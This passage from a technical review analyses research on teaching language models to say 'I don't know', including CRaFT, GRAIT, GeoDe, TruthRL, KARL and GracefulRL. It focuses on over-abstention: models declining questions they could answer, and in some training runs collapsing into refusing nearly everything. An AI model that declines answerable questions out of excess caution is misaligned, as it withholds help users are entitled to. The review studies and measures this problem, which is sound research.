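CRaFT doesn't correct labels. It leaves out questions whose labels seem likely to cause conflict, using a measure of certainty as well as correctness.

For multiple-choice questions, certainty is the negative entropy of the model's probabilities for the four letters, Σ *p* log *p*. This is 0 when all the probability is on one letter and −log 4 when it is spread evenly. For open-ended questions, the researchers sample ten responses, convert each to a vector with a separate language model, and use the average cosine similarity over all pairs as the certainty. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times therefore counts as certain even though it is incorrect.

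The selection has four steps:

1. Measure the model's correctness and certainty on every question.
2. Carry out the rehearsal run and measure correctness again.
3. Treat questions at or above a correctness threshold as known. Of those below it, keep only the ones whose correctness fell during rehearsal.
4. Choose the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown questions with the lowest, and make "I don't know" the target for the unknown ones.

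The researchers justify using certainty mathematically. They argue that a tiny change in a question's representation can change whether the top answer is correct, whereas entropy changes smoothly, so similar questions should have similar certainty. But for multiple-choice questions, they measure correctness by the probability of the correct answer, which also changes smoothly. A simpler explanation for the lower conflict rate is that step 4 takes questions from opposite ends of the certainty scale and discards those in between.

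Step 4 favours unknown questions on which the model's answers vary, so it tends to leave out those where the model gives the same wrong answer each time. These errors are especially hard for users to detect.

The final training set has four unknown questions for every known one, with 5,000 questions in total for MMLU and 10,000 for TriviaQA. At a correctness threshold of 0.5, the rehearsal filter would leave Llama 3 with only about 1,600 unknown MMLU questions, but this ratio requires 4,000. The researchers presumably used a higher threshold or applied the filter less strictly.

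### The Truthful Helpfulness Score

The CRaFT researchers argue that earlier measures can rank a worse model above a better one, so they propose their own, the Truthful Helpfulness Score. They define it geometrically, but it reduces to a short formula. Let *c* and *w* be the shares of questions that the tuned model answers correctly and wrongly, and *c₀* and *w₀* the same shares for the original model. Then

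score = *c* − *w* × (*c₀* / *w₀*).

On TriviaQA, the original Llama 2 7B chat model answered 54.0% of questions correctly and 46.0% wrongly. After training with the standard recipe, it answered 41.3% correctly and 18.3% wrongly. The trained model's score is 0.413 − 0.183 × (0.540 / 0.460), or about 0.20. The original model scores 0, as does any model with the same ratio of correct to wrong answers, however often it abstains. A model that answers everything correctly scores 1.

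This is the same scoring rule as in the first section, with the error penalty λ set to the original model's ratio of correct to wrong answers. The penalty therefore differs for each model and dataset. It is about 0.4 for Llama 2 on Natural Questions and about 4.1 for Llama 3 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

If the original model attempts every question, declining a question raises the score when the model's chance of getting it right is below its average accuracy. Llama 3 starts at about 81% accuracy on ARC-Challenge, so its score improves if it declines a question it has a 75% chance of getting right. A higher score can therefore come with more false abstentions, so the underlying counts matter too.

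### Fewer errors, and fewer correct answers

The table compares CRaFT with the standard recipe, which selects questions by correctness alone. The models tested on MMLU and ARC-Challenge were tuned on MMLU, and the others were tuned on TriviaQA. Figures are percentages of all questions.

| Model | Test set | Standard recipe: correct | Standard recipe: wrong | CRaFT: correct | CRaFT: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
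| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 44.5 | 39.6 | 43.9 | 36.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | ARC-Challenge | 55.8 | 38.1 | 54.7 | 35.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA | 41.3 | 18.3 | 38.5 | 12.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | Natural Questions | 16.2 | 27.6 | 15.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | MMLU | 63.9 | 21.6 | 53.3 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | ARC-Challenge | 79.4 | 16.2 | 74.1 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 45.4 | 13.2 | 43.5 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Natural Questions | 17.2 | 25.6 | 19.0 | 27.5 |

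CRaFT has the higher Truthful Helpfulness Score in all eight rows, but it gives fewer correct answers in seven of them, so its advantage comes mainly from making fewer errors. The clearest example is Llama 3 on MMLU, where CRaFT cuts errors by 12 points but also cuts correct answers by almost 11. This tradeoff can be worthwhile. With a penalty of 1 point for every wrong answer, CRaFT beats the standard recipe in six of the eight rows. But these results don't support the paper's claim that CRaFT reduces over-abstention.

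The researchers also tested each half of the method separately. Filtering only for dynamic conflict gave fewer correct answers than the standard recipe in all eight cases. If outdated labels were a major cause of false abstention, removing them should have increased the number of correct answers. However, the ratio of known to unknown questions was fixed, so other unknown questions replaced the discarded ones.

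On open-ended questions, filtering only by certainty gave more correct answers in all four cases, but also more errors. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, correct answers rose by 3.9 points, more than the 2.2-point rise in wrong ones. For Llama 3, wrong answers rose more, by 4.8 points compared with 3.7 for correct ones. On the multiple-choice tests, the same filter reduced correct answers in all four cases.

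### What plain fine-tuning does

Two controls in the CRaFT experiments help separate abstentions from new errors: an untuned model told it could say "I don't know" and a model fine-tuned only on ordinary answers. The table shows their results on TriviaQA, with "Declined" calculated by subtracting correct and wrong answers from the total.

| Version | Llama 2: correct | Llama 2: wrong | Llama 2: declined | Llama 3: correct | Llama 3: wrong | Llama 3: declined |
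|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 54.0 | 46.0 | 0.0 | 66.8 | 33.2 | 0.0 |
| Untuned, told it may decline | 37.0 | 21.7 | 41.3 | 53.9 | 20.8 | 25.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 48.6 | 44.5 | 6.9 | 55.0 | 38.1 | 6.9 |
| Standard recipe | 41.3 | 18.3 | 40.4 | 45.4 | 13.2 | 41.4 |

Plain fine-tuning, which had no "I don't know" targets, still lowered the share of correct answers by 5.4 points for Llama 2 and 11.8 points for Llama 3. These losses are about two-fifths and just over half the size of those under the standard recipe. Some of the lost answers may have become abstentions, because the researchers tested the models with a prompt that allowed them to decline. For Llama 3, however, wrong answers also rose by 4.9 points, so part of the loss was new errors. Fu and colleagues found a similar effect when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA facts. Accuracy rose from 68% to 87% on the training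 questions but fell from 67% to 55% on held-out questions.

A prompt telling the untuned Llama 2 that it could decline also lowered its correct answers by 17 points, more than the standard recipe did. The model tuned with the recipe gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the untuned model with this prompt. Llama 3 showed the usual trade-off, as tuning reduced both correct and wrong answers.

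How researchers update the model can matter more than CRaFT's choice of questions. In the original TriviaQA experiments, the team adjusted all of the model's weights. In a later study, some of the same researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. With LoRA, Llama 2 answered 52.2% of questions correctly after the standard recipe and declined 12%, compared with 41.3% and 40% when all the weights were adjusted. CRaFT's correct answers also rose with LoRA, from 38.5% to 47.8%, but its errors rose from 12.9% to 28.1%. So although bad labels may contribute to false abstention, they alone don't determine how often a tuned model abstains.

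LoRA also makes it easier to see that plain fine-tuning can reduce accuracy. Llama 3's share of correct answers fell from 66.8% to 60.0%, and the whole drop came from new errors because the model never abstained. Llama 2's share did not fall.

### GRAIT: choosing examples by their gradients

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report these LoRA results in *GRAIT*. They look for training examples that teach abstention with the least effect on known questions. To find them, they use gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model's weights. If two examples have similar gradients, training on one also tends to lower the model's loss on the other.

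Let *g(x)* be the gradient from training the model to say "I don't know" to question *x*. Let *G*ᵤ be the average of these gradients over unknown questions, and *G*ₖ the average over known questions if they had the same "I don't know" target. GRAIT computes two scores for each unknown question:

refusal influence = *g(x)* · *G*ᵤ

stable influence = *g(x)* · (*G*ᵤ − *G*ₖ)

A question's refusal influence is high if training on it would make the model more likely to decline unknown questions in general. Its stable influence is its refusal influence minus the effect of that training on known questions. GRAIT selects the unknown questions with the highest refusal influence, then gives more weight in training to those with high stable influence.

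The weighting, the part meant to reduce over-abstention, increased the share of correct answers by 0.3 to 1.7 points for both models on all four test sets. It changed errors by no more than 1.4 points.

The complete method leads to much more abstention than the standard recipe, with fewer correct answers and fewer wrong ones in all eight comparisons. For Llama 3 on MMLU, correct answers fall from 63.9% to 50.4% and wrong answers from 21.6% to 6.9%. Zhu and colleagues report no false-abstention rate and ran no forced-answer test.

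Another of their experiments is awkward for the theory of static conflict. They varied which known questions Llama 3 trained on and tested it on MMLU:

| Known questions used in training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the highest correctness | 50.4% | 6.9% | 42.7% |
| A random selection | 61.4% | 20.5% | 18.1% |
| Those with the lowest correctness | 64.0% | 25.3% | 10.7% |

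Using the highest-correctness questions separates known from unknown most clearly, so it should reduce static conflict. But it produced by far the most abstentions and the fewest correct answers. The researchers attribute this to clearer separation helping the model learn to decline. If so, conflicting labels may sometimes limit abstention rather than cause too much of it.

Moving the boundary between known and unknown also made little difference. With correctness thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, the Truthful Helpfulness Score on MMLU stayed between 36.3 and 37.4 on a 100-point scale. In Cheng and colleagues' threshold sweep, stricter labels reduced correct answers, but they also added "I don't know" targets, whereas GRAIT kept the ratio of known to unknown questions fixed. The number of "I don't know" targets may therefore matter more than the exact boundary.

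Zhu and colleagues conclude that over-abstention can be "alleviated, but not completely eliminated". The unknown questions that best taught the model to decline other unknown questions also tended to make it decline known ones (the two effects had a correlation of 0.886, where 1 is perfect). GRAIT also calculates its gradients from the original model, so it doesn't account for changes in an example's influence during training.

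### Removing questions near the boundary

*Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) attributes over-abstention to a "gray zone" of questions for which the model's internal state doesn't clearly indicate whether it knows the answer. A correct response to one of these questions may be a lucky guess, and a wrong one may be only a formatting failure. Their method, GeoDe, removes these questions before training.

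They first label 10,000 TriviaQA questions by whether the model answers correctly. They then train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the model's internal activations. Each of the remaining questions gets a signed distance from the probe's boundary,

*d* = (*w* · *x* + *b*) / ‖*w*‖,

where *x* is the vector of activations and *w* and *b* are the probe's learned parameters. GeoDe keeps the 25% of questions farthest from the boundary on either side. The probe's prediction then replaces the usual label, so a question with a negative *d* gets "I don't know" even if the model happened to answer it correctly.

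The probe was indeed least reliable near its boundary. In the nearest tenth of questions, its AUROC was below 0.6, not far above chance.

An and colleagues report separate F1 scores for answering known questions and for declining unknown ones. The first combines the share of known questions that the model answers with the share of its answers that are to known questions. The second does the same for declining unknown questions. The table compares GeoDe with R-Tuning on TriviaQA, using the probe version that reads the model's activations before it answers.

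| Model | R-Tuning: answering | R-Tuning: declining | GeoDe: answering | GeoDe: declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.3 | 71.6 | 80.9 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8 | 74.3 | 77.7 | 77.4 |

Unlike CRaFT and GRAIT, GeoDe improves both sides in these tests. But the F1 scores count false abstentions and wrong answers together, so they don't give a false-abstention rate. If both tuned versions of a model answer the same small share of known questions wrongly, a rough estimate is that GeoDe reduced the false-abstention rate by about six to eight percentage points for Llama 3 and by two points or less for Qwen3.

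The study also tested a simpler filter, which kept only questions that the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times. This removes all the borderline cases in the calculation at the start of this section. For Qwen3 on TriviaQA, the filter raised the declining score from 74.3 to 77.0 but left the answering score almost unchanged, at 75.5. On Natural Questions, the answering score rose by 1.3 points. If borderline labels caused most false abstentions, removing them should have raised the answering scores more.

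Training only on the quarter of questions nearest the boundary gave a similar result. Compared with training on the farthest quarter, it lowered Qwen3's declining score on TriviaQA by 6.2 points but its answering score by only 2.5. Noisy labels harmed the model mostly by making it worse at declining unknown questions.

The mix of targets had a clearer effect on how often the model answered. With the training set fixed at 20,000 questions, a larger share of known questions produced more correct answers and more wrong ones. The effect was strong on TriviaQA and SciQ and weaker on the harder question sets. An and colleagues infer that too many "I don't know" targets may cause over-abstention, and that this kind of tuning can't eliminate over-abstention and hallucination at the same time. This is also relevant to CRaFT and GRAIT, which both use four unknown questions for every known one.

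GeoDe did not improve every result. On SciQ, Qwen3's answering score was 81.8 with GeoDe, compared with 86.5 with R-Tuning. The method also depends on a simple linear probe, which may work less well in larger models, and the researchers tested no model above eight billion parameters.

### Tracing abstention to individual examples

All of these methods assume that particular training examples have a large effect on abstention. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this assumption on a general instruction-tuning dataset of 64,000 examples. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. They applied these to abstention on 300 questions, most of which had no known answer or rested on a false premise.

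For each of four models, the researchers selected the 1,600 examples (2.5% of the data) predicted to encourage abstention most and the 1,600 predicted to discourage it most. One encouraging example was a request for the social security number of Alice from *Alice in Wonderland*, with a response that declined to give one. The researchers then retrained each model from the start after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight, or replacing their responses.

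Deleting or upweighting the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing their responses with statements of not knowing had a much stronger effect. Without replacements, OLMo 2 7B declined to answer 47% of unanswerable questions. This rose to 63% when the replaced responses came from examples predicted to discourage abstention, but only to 50% when the same number of responses were chosen at random.

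False abstentions rose too. Precision, the share of abstentions that were warranted, fell from 77% to 68%. Together with the published accuracy, these figures imply that the model declined roughly 11% of answerable questions before the change and 25% after it, compared with about 15% after random replacements. Using "I don't know" as the target for one example in forty can therefore more than double the false-abstention rate if those targets are placed where they have the most influence.

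These results support the claim that the targets on a small number of examples can have a large effect. They give less support to remedies that filter the data, since deleting the influential examples did little. However, almost all of that dataset is ordinary instructions and responses, whereas most targets in CRaFT's training data are "I don't know", so deleting those could have a larger effect.

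The study also provides little evidence about whether a label matches a particular model's knowledge, because it uses AbstentionBench, whose labels don't depend on what the tested model knows. Luo and colleagues didn't run the most direct test of this view, which would be to correct mistaken known/unknown labels while keeping the number of "I don't know" targets the same, then measure false abstentions by making the model answer.

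## Second view: the training objective does not charge for false abstentions

Other researchers attribute over-abstention to the training objective rather than to how the training questions are labelled. Supervised fine-tuning only trains a model to imitate its targets, with no specific penalty for unnecessary refusals. On this view, the objective should include such a penalty, so that training weighs lost correct answers against avoided errors. Cheng and colleagues found that preference optimization reduced false abstentions compared with supervised tuning, which fits this view.

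Supervised tuning does penalize a model for declining a known question, because the target there is the answer. But it penalizes a wrong answer in the same way, so researchers can't specify how much worse one is than the other. With a reward they can. Suppose a correct answer earns *r*_c, an abstention *r*_a and a wrong answer *r*_w. Declining a question that the model would have got right then costs *r*_c − *r*_a, and answering pays on average when the chance of being right exceeds

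break-even point = (*r*_a − *r*_w) / (*r*_c − *r*_w).

Most studies of such rewards never make the model answer the questions it declined. They infer false abstentions from a drop in correct answers, so here too the estimate depends on the baseline. A model given the same training but no reason to decline is a harder baseline to match than an untuned model told that it may decline.

### Two early attempts

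Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a special "I don't know" token to a model's vocabulary and continued its training on ordinary text. Whenever the model's top guess for the next token was wrong, they moved part of the target from the correct token to the new one:

share moved = ½ × (1 − probability of correct token / probability of top token).

If the correct token has a probability of 0.2 and the top one 0.5, the new token receives 30% of the target. When the top guess is right, the loss instead gains a term −log(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability of the new token. This term explicitly penalizes false abstention. Without it and the factor of ½, training collapsed and the model put most of its probability on the new token every time.

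Cohen and colleagues measured false abstentions directly, as the share of items that the original model got right but the tuned model declined. The extra penalty lowered this rate with little loss of correct abstentions. The loss of correct answers varied widely between datasets. For Mistral-7B, the share of questions it answered correctly stayed at 52.0% on TriviaQA but fell from 35.5% to 20.5% on PopQA, another set of factual questions.

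In *Rejection Improves Reliability*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used preference pairs to penalize false abstentions. They call the method reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback. They sampled several responses to each question. If all were correct, they marked an answer as better than a refusal, and if none were, they marked a refusal as better than a wrong answer. If the results were mixed, they paired a correct answer with a wrong one and left refusal out. They then trained a reward model on these pairs and used it to train Llama 2 7B chat.

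On arithmetic problems, correct answers fell from 36.1% for the untuned model to 31.9%, while wrong answers fell from 59.4% to 11.9%. The researchers also tried fixed rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. That model gave fewer correct answers (27.6%) and more wrong ones (32.4%) than the first version. They did not measure false abstentions, so the evidence for them is the drop in correct answers from the untuned model.

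### TruthRL: a fixed price

The same fixed rewards worked much better for Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each question and compares them with one another. Each response gets an advantage,

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely.

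If a group of *G* responses contains *n*_c correct and *n*_w wrong ones, its mean reward is (*n*_c − *n*_w)/*G*. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive when wrong answers outnumber correct ones and negative when the reverse is true. This follows from the break-even point of one half. A group with one correct answer and six wrong ones therefore still encourages abstention, although Wei and colleagues describe any group with a correct response as penalizing it.

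They trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The table shows closed-book results on CRAG's test questions, as percentages of all questions. "Always-answer reward" means reinforcement learning in which an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: correct | Llama 3.1 8B: wrong | Qwen2.5 7B: correct | Qwen2.5 7B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 40.1 | 44.5 | 30.6 | 48.1 |
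| Plain supervised tuning | 28.9 | 71.1 | 24.3 | 75.7 |
| R-Tuning | 25.8 | 39.5 | 14.5 | 21.9 |
| Always-answer reward | 42.8 | 57.2 | 35.3 | 64.5 |
| TruthRL | 38.7 | 16.3 | 24.9 | 8.7 |

Llama's share of correct answers was only 1.4 points lower with TruthRL than with prompting, but it was 4.1 points lower than with the always-answer reward, a loss of about a tenth of its correct answers. For Qwen, the loss relative to the always-answer reward was 10.4 points, or 29%. These are net losses, so new correct answers elsewhere may have offset some false abstentions.

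The comparison with R-Tuning supports this view less than it appears to. Plain supervised tuning lowers accuracy by itself, as in the CRaFT experiments, and here it accounts for 11.2 of the 14.3 points that Llama lost under R-Tuning. The same problem affects the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The R-Tuning model declined 91.3% of them, including at least nine in ten of those the prompted model had solved, while the TruthRL model declined 2.7%. But plain supervised tuning had cut accuracy on these problems from 83.0% to 16.3%, so the R-Tuning model may no longer have been able to solve most of the problems it declined.

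Wei and colleagues provide better evidence that the reward for abstaining matters. They changed only that reward in an experiment that tested Llama on CRAG, this time with retrieved documents.

| Abstention reward | Break-even point | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

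Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct answers by only 1.1 points. Raising it again to +0.5 cut correct answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by 3.6 points, which the researchers call excessive abstention. If the extra abstentions replaced those answers, about 63% of the answers given up were correct. But at a reward of +0.5, a model scores higher on average by declining any question it has less than a 75% chance of getting right. The model therefore seems to have responded sensibly to a reward that was set too high.

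### Reinforced Hesitation: a higher penalty for errors

*Honesty over Accuracy* keeps the abstention reward at 0 and varies the error penalty λ instead, a method called Reinforced Hesitation. Besides the mathematics experiment in the first section, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. Two-thirds of the puzzles were easy and one-third were hard.

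With λ = 1, the model declined about 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% of the hard ones, and its error rate fell from 15% to below 2%. It abstained selectively, but it looks too cautious for a penalty under which answering and abstaining break even at a 50% chance of being correct. The version trained without a penalty solved 84% of all puzzles, so even if it solved every easy one, it must have solved at least half of the hard ones.

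Asking again gives a more direct indication. The researchers had the λ = 1 model retry each puzzle it declined, up to 64 attempts in all, until it gave an answer. Correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% of all puzzles and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, so nearly four in five of the new answers were correct. A single forced answer might be right less often, because the model could still decline on every attempt in this test and may have answered only when its reasoning happened to go well.

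Larger penalties made training less stable. At λ = 10, the model declined 97% of easy puzzles around step 80 of training, but only 10% by step 300. At λ = 20, it ended up declining everything. Che and colleagues prove that error penalties can produce this outcome.

On the mathematics problems, a penalty of 1 lowered wrong answers from 11.4% to about 6% and reduced correct answers by only about one point. A penalty of 10 lowered wrong answers to under 3%, but correct answers fell to about 63% and the model declined 34% of the problems. This is the most direct evidence on false abstention from a fixed reward because of the sister-model test in the first section, although that test measures what another model could solve rather than what the abstaining model could.

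Training a separate model for each penalty takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also trained one model with a randomly chosen penalty stated in each prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models.

### TIAR: a stronger signal at the same break-even point

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, object that a fixed reward for abstention ignores how hard each question is. Their method estimates the model's success rate from the group of responses that GRPO already samples:

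*p* = *n*_c / (*n*_c + *n*_w).

Here *p* is the success rate among attempted questions. With rewards of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, answering earns 2*p* − 1 on average. The abstention reward derived from *p* is 1 − 2*p*, the expected loss avoided by declining minus the expected gain given up. The table compares this abstention reward with the fixed reward.

| Success rate *p* | Average reward for answering | TIAR reward for abstaining | Benefit of abstaining, fixed reward of 0 | Benefit of abstaining, TIAR |
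|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | +0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 |

TIAR doubles the size of the benefit of abstaining, but the benefit still changes sign when *p* is one half, the only point where 1 − 2*p* equals 2*p* − 1. TIAR therefore strengthens the incentive to make the decisions that TruthRL's reward already favours, without changing which questions the model should decline.

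When Pan and colleagues used this reward directly, the new abstention rewards shifted the group mean and weakened the signal for correct answers to hard questions, and average accuracy fell by 0.76 points. Their final method instead computes advantages with the fixed rewards and then adds 1 − 2*p* to the advantage of each abstention. In a group of eight with four correct answers, one wrong answer and three abstentions, this moves the advantage of abstaining from about −0.5 to about −1.1.

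The measured effect is small. Pan and colleagues tested TIAR on AbstentionBench. Their main baseline was TruthRL's fixed reward, under the same training settings. For Llama 3.1 8B, TIAR had a higher F1 score for abstention than the baseline on 17 of 31 datasets and higher accuracy on 11 of 24. Its average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% for the baseline. Precision rose on three of the six datasets they report in detail and fell on the other three.

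Each result comes from one training run of 20 steps on 656 questions, so differences of this size could be chance. A weaker version of the adjustment, multiplied by 0.3, cut accuracy on one dataset from 54% to 37%, while the full version gave 55%. That is hard to explain unless training runs vary a lot. The study doesn't give a false-abstention rate, and AbstentionBench's labels don't depend on what the model knows.

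### KARL and the abstention trap

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained models with TruthRL's fixed rewards on Natural Questions and found a larger loss of correct answers than Wei and colleagues had. They attribute the loss to an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the abstentions always have a positive advantage, however small the difference between the two rewards. The model therefore learns to abstain before it learns to recall more answers. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the advantages are zero and learning stops. With the smallest batch size they tried, 64, the model quickly reached 100% abstention.

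Their alternative penalizes abstaining on a question that the model can answer. An abstention receives −1, the same as a wrong answer, if any response in the group is correct, and +1 if none is. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use this reward and the other half use an always-answer reward, which gives an abstention no advantage over a wrong answer. In the second stage, every question uses the new reward.

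| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: correct | Llama 3.1 8B: declined | Llama 3.1 8B: wrong | Qwen2.5 7B: correct | Qwen2.5 7B: declined | Qwen2.5 7B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 |
| Always-answer reward | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 37.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| TruthRL's rewards | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 |

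KARL gave 24% fewer correct answers than the always-answer baseline with Llama and 29% fewer with Qwen. Those losses are much smaller than the 38% and 68% under TruthRL's rewards, but they suggest that KARL suppresses some of the models' ability to answer. Gao and colleagues conclude that it does not, and KARL did give more correct answers than the prompted models. However, they inferred false abstentions from accuracy and did not run a forced-answer test.

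The new reward was not enough by itself. When Gao and colleagues used it from the start, without the always-answer questions, Llama answered 36.0% of questions correctly and declined 50.0%, almost the same as with the fixed rewards. They say the penalties made the model explore its knowledge less.

A short calculation suggests a more specific reason. Suppose that *n* of the other responses in a group attempt the question, each with a chance *p* of being right. Before GRPO compares the rewards, abstaining earns more on average than answering if

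(1 − *p*)ⁿ > *p*.

With seven other attempts, this holds only when *p* is below about 0.2, so the reward strongly favours answering. With one other attempt, the break-even point is 0.5. If all the other responses are abstentions, abstaining always earns +1, which is better than answering whenever *p* is below 1. The penalty for false abstention therefore disappears just when the model is abstaining too much. The first stage of training helps by keeping the model attempting questions, but it can go too far. When every question in that stage used the always-answer reward, the model stopped abstaining altogether and never relearned to abstain in the second stage.

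### AWA-RL: cutting the reward when a model declines too often

An estimate made before abstention training avoids this dependence on the model's current willingness to answer. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, take this approach with search agents, models that look up information several times before they answer. Their method, AWA-RL, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and, for an abstention,

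*r*_a = 1 − *p*^γ − penalty.

Here *p* is the rate at which a version of the model trained without abstention answers that question correctly, with a minimum of 0.05. The "courage" factor γ, between 0 and 1, inflates the estimate of the model's ability, which lowers the reward for declining. Ignoring the penalty, the break-even point is 0.5 at γ = 1 and about 0.25 at γ = 0.2.

The penalty depends on how often the model abstains across a whole batch of questions. Suppose the estimates imply that it should decline 20% of a batch, but it declines 40%. At γ = 0.2, the base reward for abstaining on a question with *p* = 0.5 is about 0.13. The penalty for excess abstention is about 0.28, which lowers the reward to about −0.15, below the reward for a wrong answer. If the model declines too rarely, the reward for abstaining goes up instead. The penalty applies to every abstention in the batch, including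 the warranted ones, although the reward for abstaining is still higher on harder questions than on easier ones.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples from a stronger model. The results below are averages over three sets of questions that require several searches. Figures are percentages of all questions, and the share of wrong answers is calculated by subtraction.

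| Abstention reward | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 55.2 | 1.2 | 43.6 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 23.9 | 27.3 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 19.2 | 27.9 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8 | 38.3 | 15.9 |

AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 and the fixed reward of 0.2 had almost the same error rate, but AWA-RL lost 2.3 points of correct answers compared with the baseline in the first row, while the fixed reward lost 6.4. That baseline is fairly demanding because it almost never abstains. However, Zhang and colleagues infer the effect from accuracy, and they singled out γ = 0.2 after comparing the results of several settings.

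Without the initial fine-tuning, a fixed abstention reward of just 0.05 led the model to decline 99.9% of questions, even though a reward that small should make declining a bad choice for most of them. At that reward, declining has the higher expected reward only when the chance of answering correctly is below 5%, and the version trained with no abstention reward answered 49% correctly. AWA-RL avoided this collapse, answering 45.9% correctly and declining 24.6% at γ = 0.2.

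### Changing the objective as well as the reward

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute such collapses to the way training maximizes average reward. The reward is 1 for a success, *c* for a safe fallback such as abstaining, and 0 for an error, so answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of success is above *c*. But as a model comes to choose the fallback almost every time, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the small probability of doing anything else. An overly cautious model therefore gets almost no signal to correct it, even if answering would earn more.

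Their method, GracefulRL, keeps the ordering of outcomes but maximizes a different quantity for each question:

(1 − *c*) log P(success) + *c* log(1 − P(error)).

The first term heavily penalizes giving up. A small increase in the probability of success raises its logarithm fifty times as much at 0.01 as at 0.5.

The new objective has the same break-even point as average reward, but the best behaviour below that point is different. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt and can't predict which attempts will succeed. If *p* is at least *c*, the model should always try under either objective. If *p* is positive but less than *c*, average reward is highest when the model never tries, whereas the new objective is highest when it tries in a share (1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*) of cases. At *c* = 0.8, for example, the model should try a quarter of the time on a problem it can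 solve one time in five. These extra attempts produce errors, but they also reveal when the model has become able to solve a problem.

In training on mathematics problems with *c* = 0.4, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to abstain every time under a standard method. With GracefulRL, the model had a success rate of 21% and an abstention rate of 58%. In a maze task, two standard methods also produced models that always used the fallback at *c* = 0.4. One of these methods had the same result at every value from 0.3 upwards, but its model hardly ever used the fallback at 0.1.

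Arora and colleagues also trained a single four-billion-parameter model to follow five instructions ranging from "very optimistic" to "quite careful", each with its own value of *c*. On AIME, a mathematics competition, switching from the most optimistic instruction to the most careful reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9% of problems and correct answers by 3.1 percentage points. The most optimistic instruction tells the model always to answer, so this is close to a forced-answer comparison. Under that instruction the model solved at most 20.9% of problems, so the drop of 3.1 points is about 15% or more of the problems it could solve. Some of these losses may have been sensible abstentions, because the careful instruction has a break-even point of 0.8.

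This model responded to instructions much more strongly than the one trained with stated penalties in *Honesty over Accuracy*. The two experiments differ in their models, problems and instruction wording as well as their training objective, so the improvement may not come from the objective alone.

Even with the logarithm, a model can get stuck abstaining, because training estimates the gradient from a limited number of responses. If all the responses to a question are abstentions, they receive equal weights and provide no signal to change. Using more responses per question makes this less likely, and it improved the results in the maze task.

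Rewarding caution can raise a model's success rate. Arora and colleagues trained a model to play Minesweeper, where uncovering a mine ends the game. A fallback reward of 0.5 for avoiding mines without finishing raised the success rate from 67.4% to 77.4% and lowered the error rate from 17.0% to 6.0%. They suggest that learning to play safely kept the model in positions from which it could still win. Declining a closed-book question has no similar benefit, because it doesn't help the model answer later.

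### Are estimated success rates just noisy labels?

Supporters of the first view could object that these methods only move the labelling problem into training. KARL treats a question as unknown when a few responses are all wrong, much as refusal-aware tuning does. If a model gets a question right 10% of the time, eight attempts will all fail 43% of the time, and KARL will then give abstention the full reward.

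The objection does not apply to TruthRL and Reinforced Hesitation, which never estimate whether a question is known. They score each response separately. With rewards of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, answering a question that the model gets right 70% of the time earns 0.4 on average, whatever happens in a particular group of responses. A few unlucky responses push the model the wrong way for one update, but later updates can correct this, whereas a wrong label in a fixed training set stays wrong every time training repeats it.

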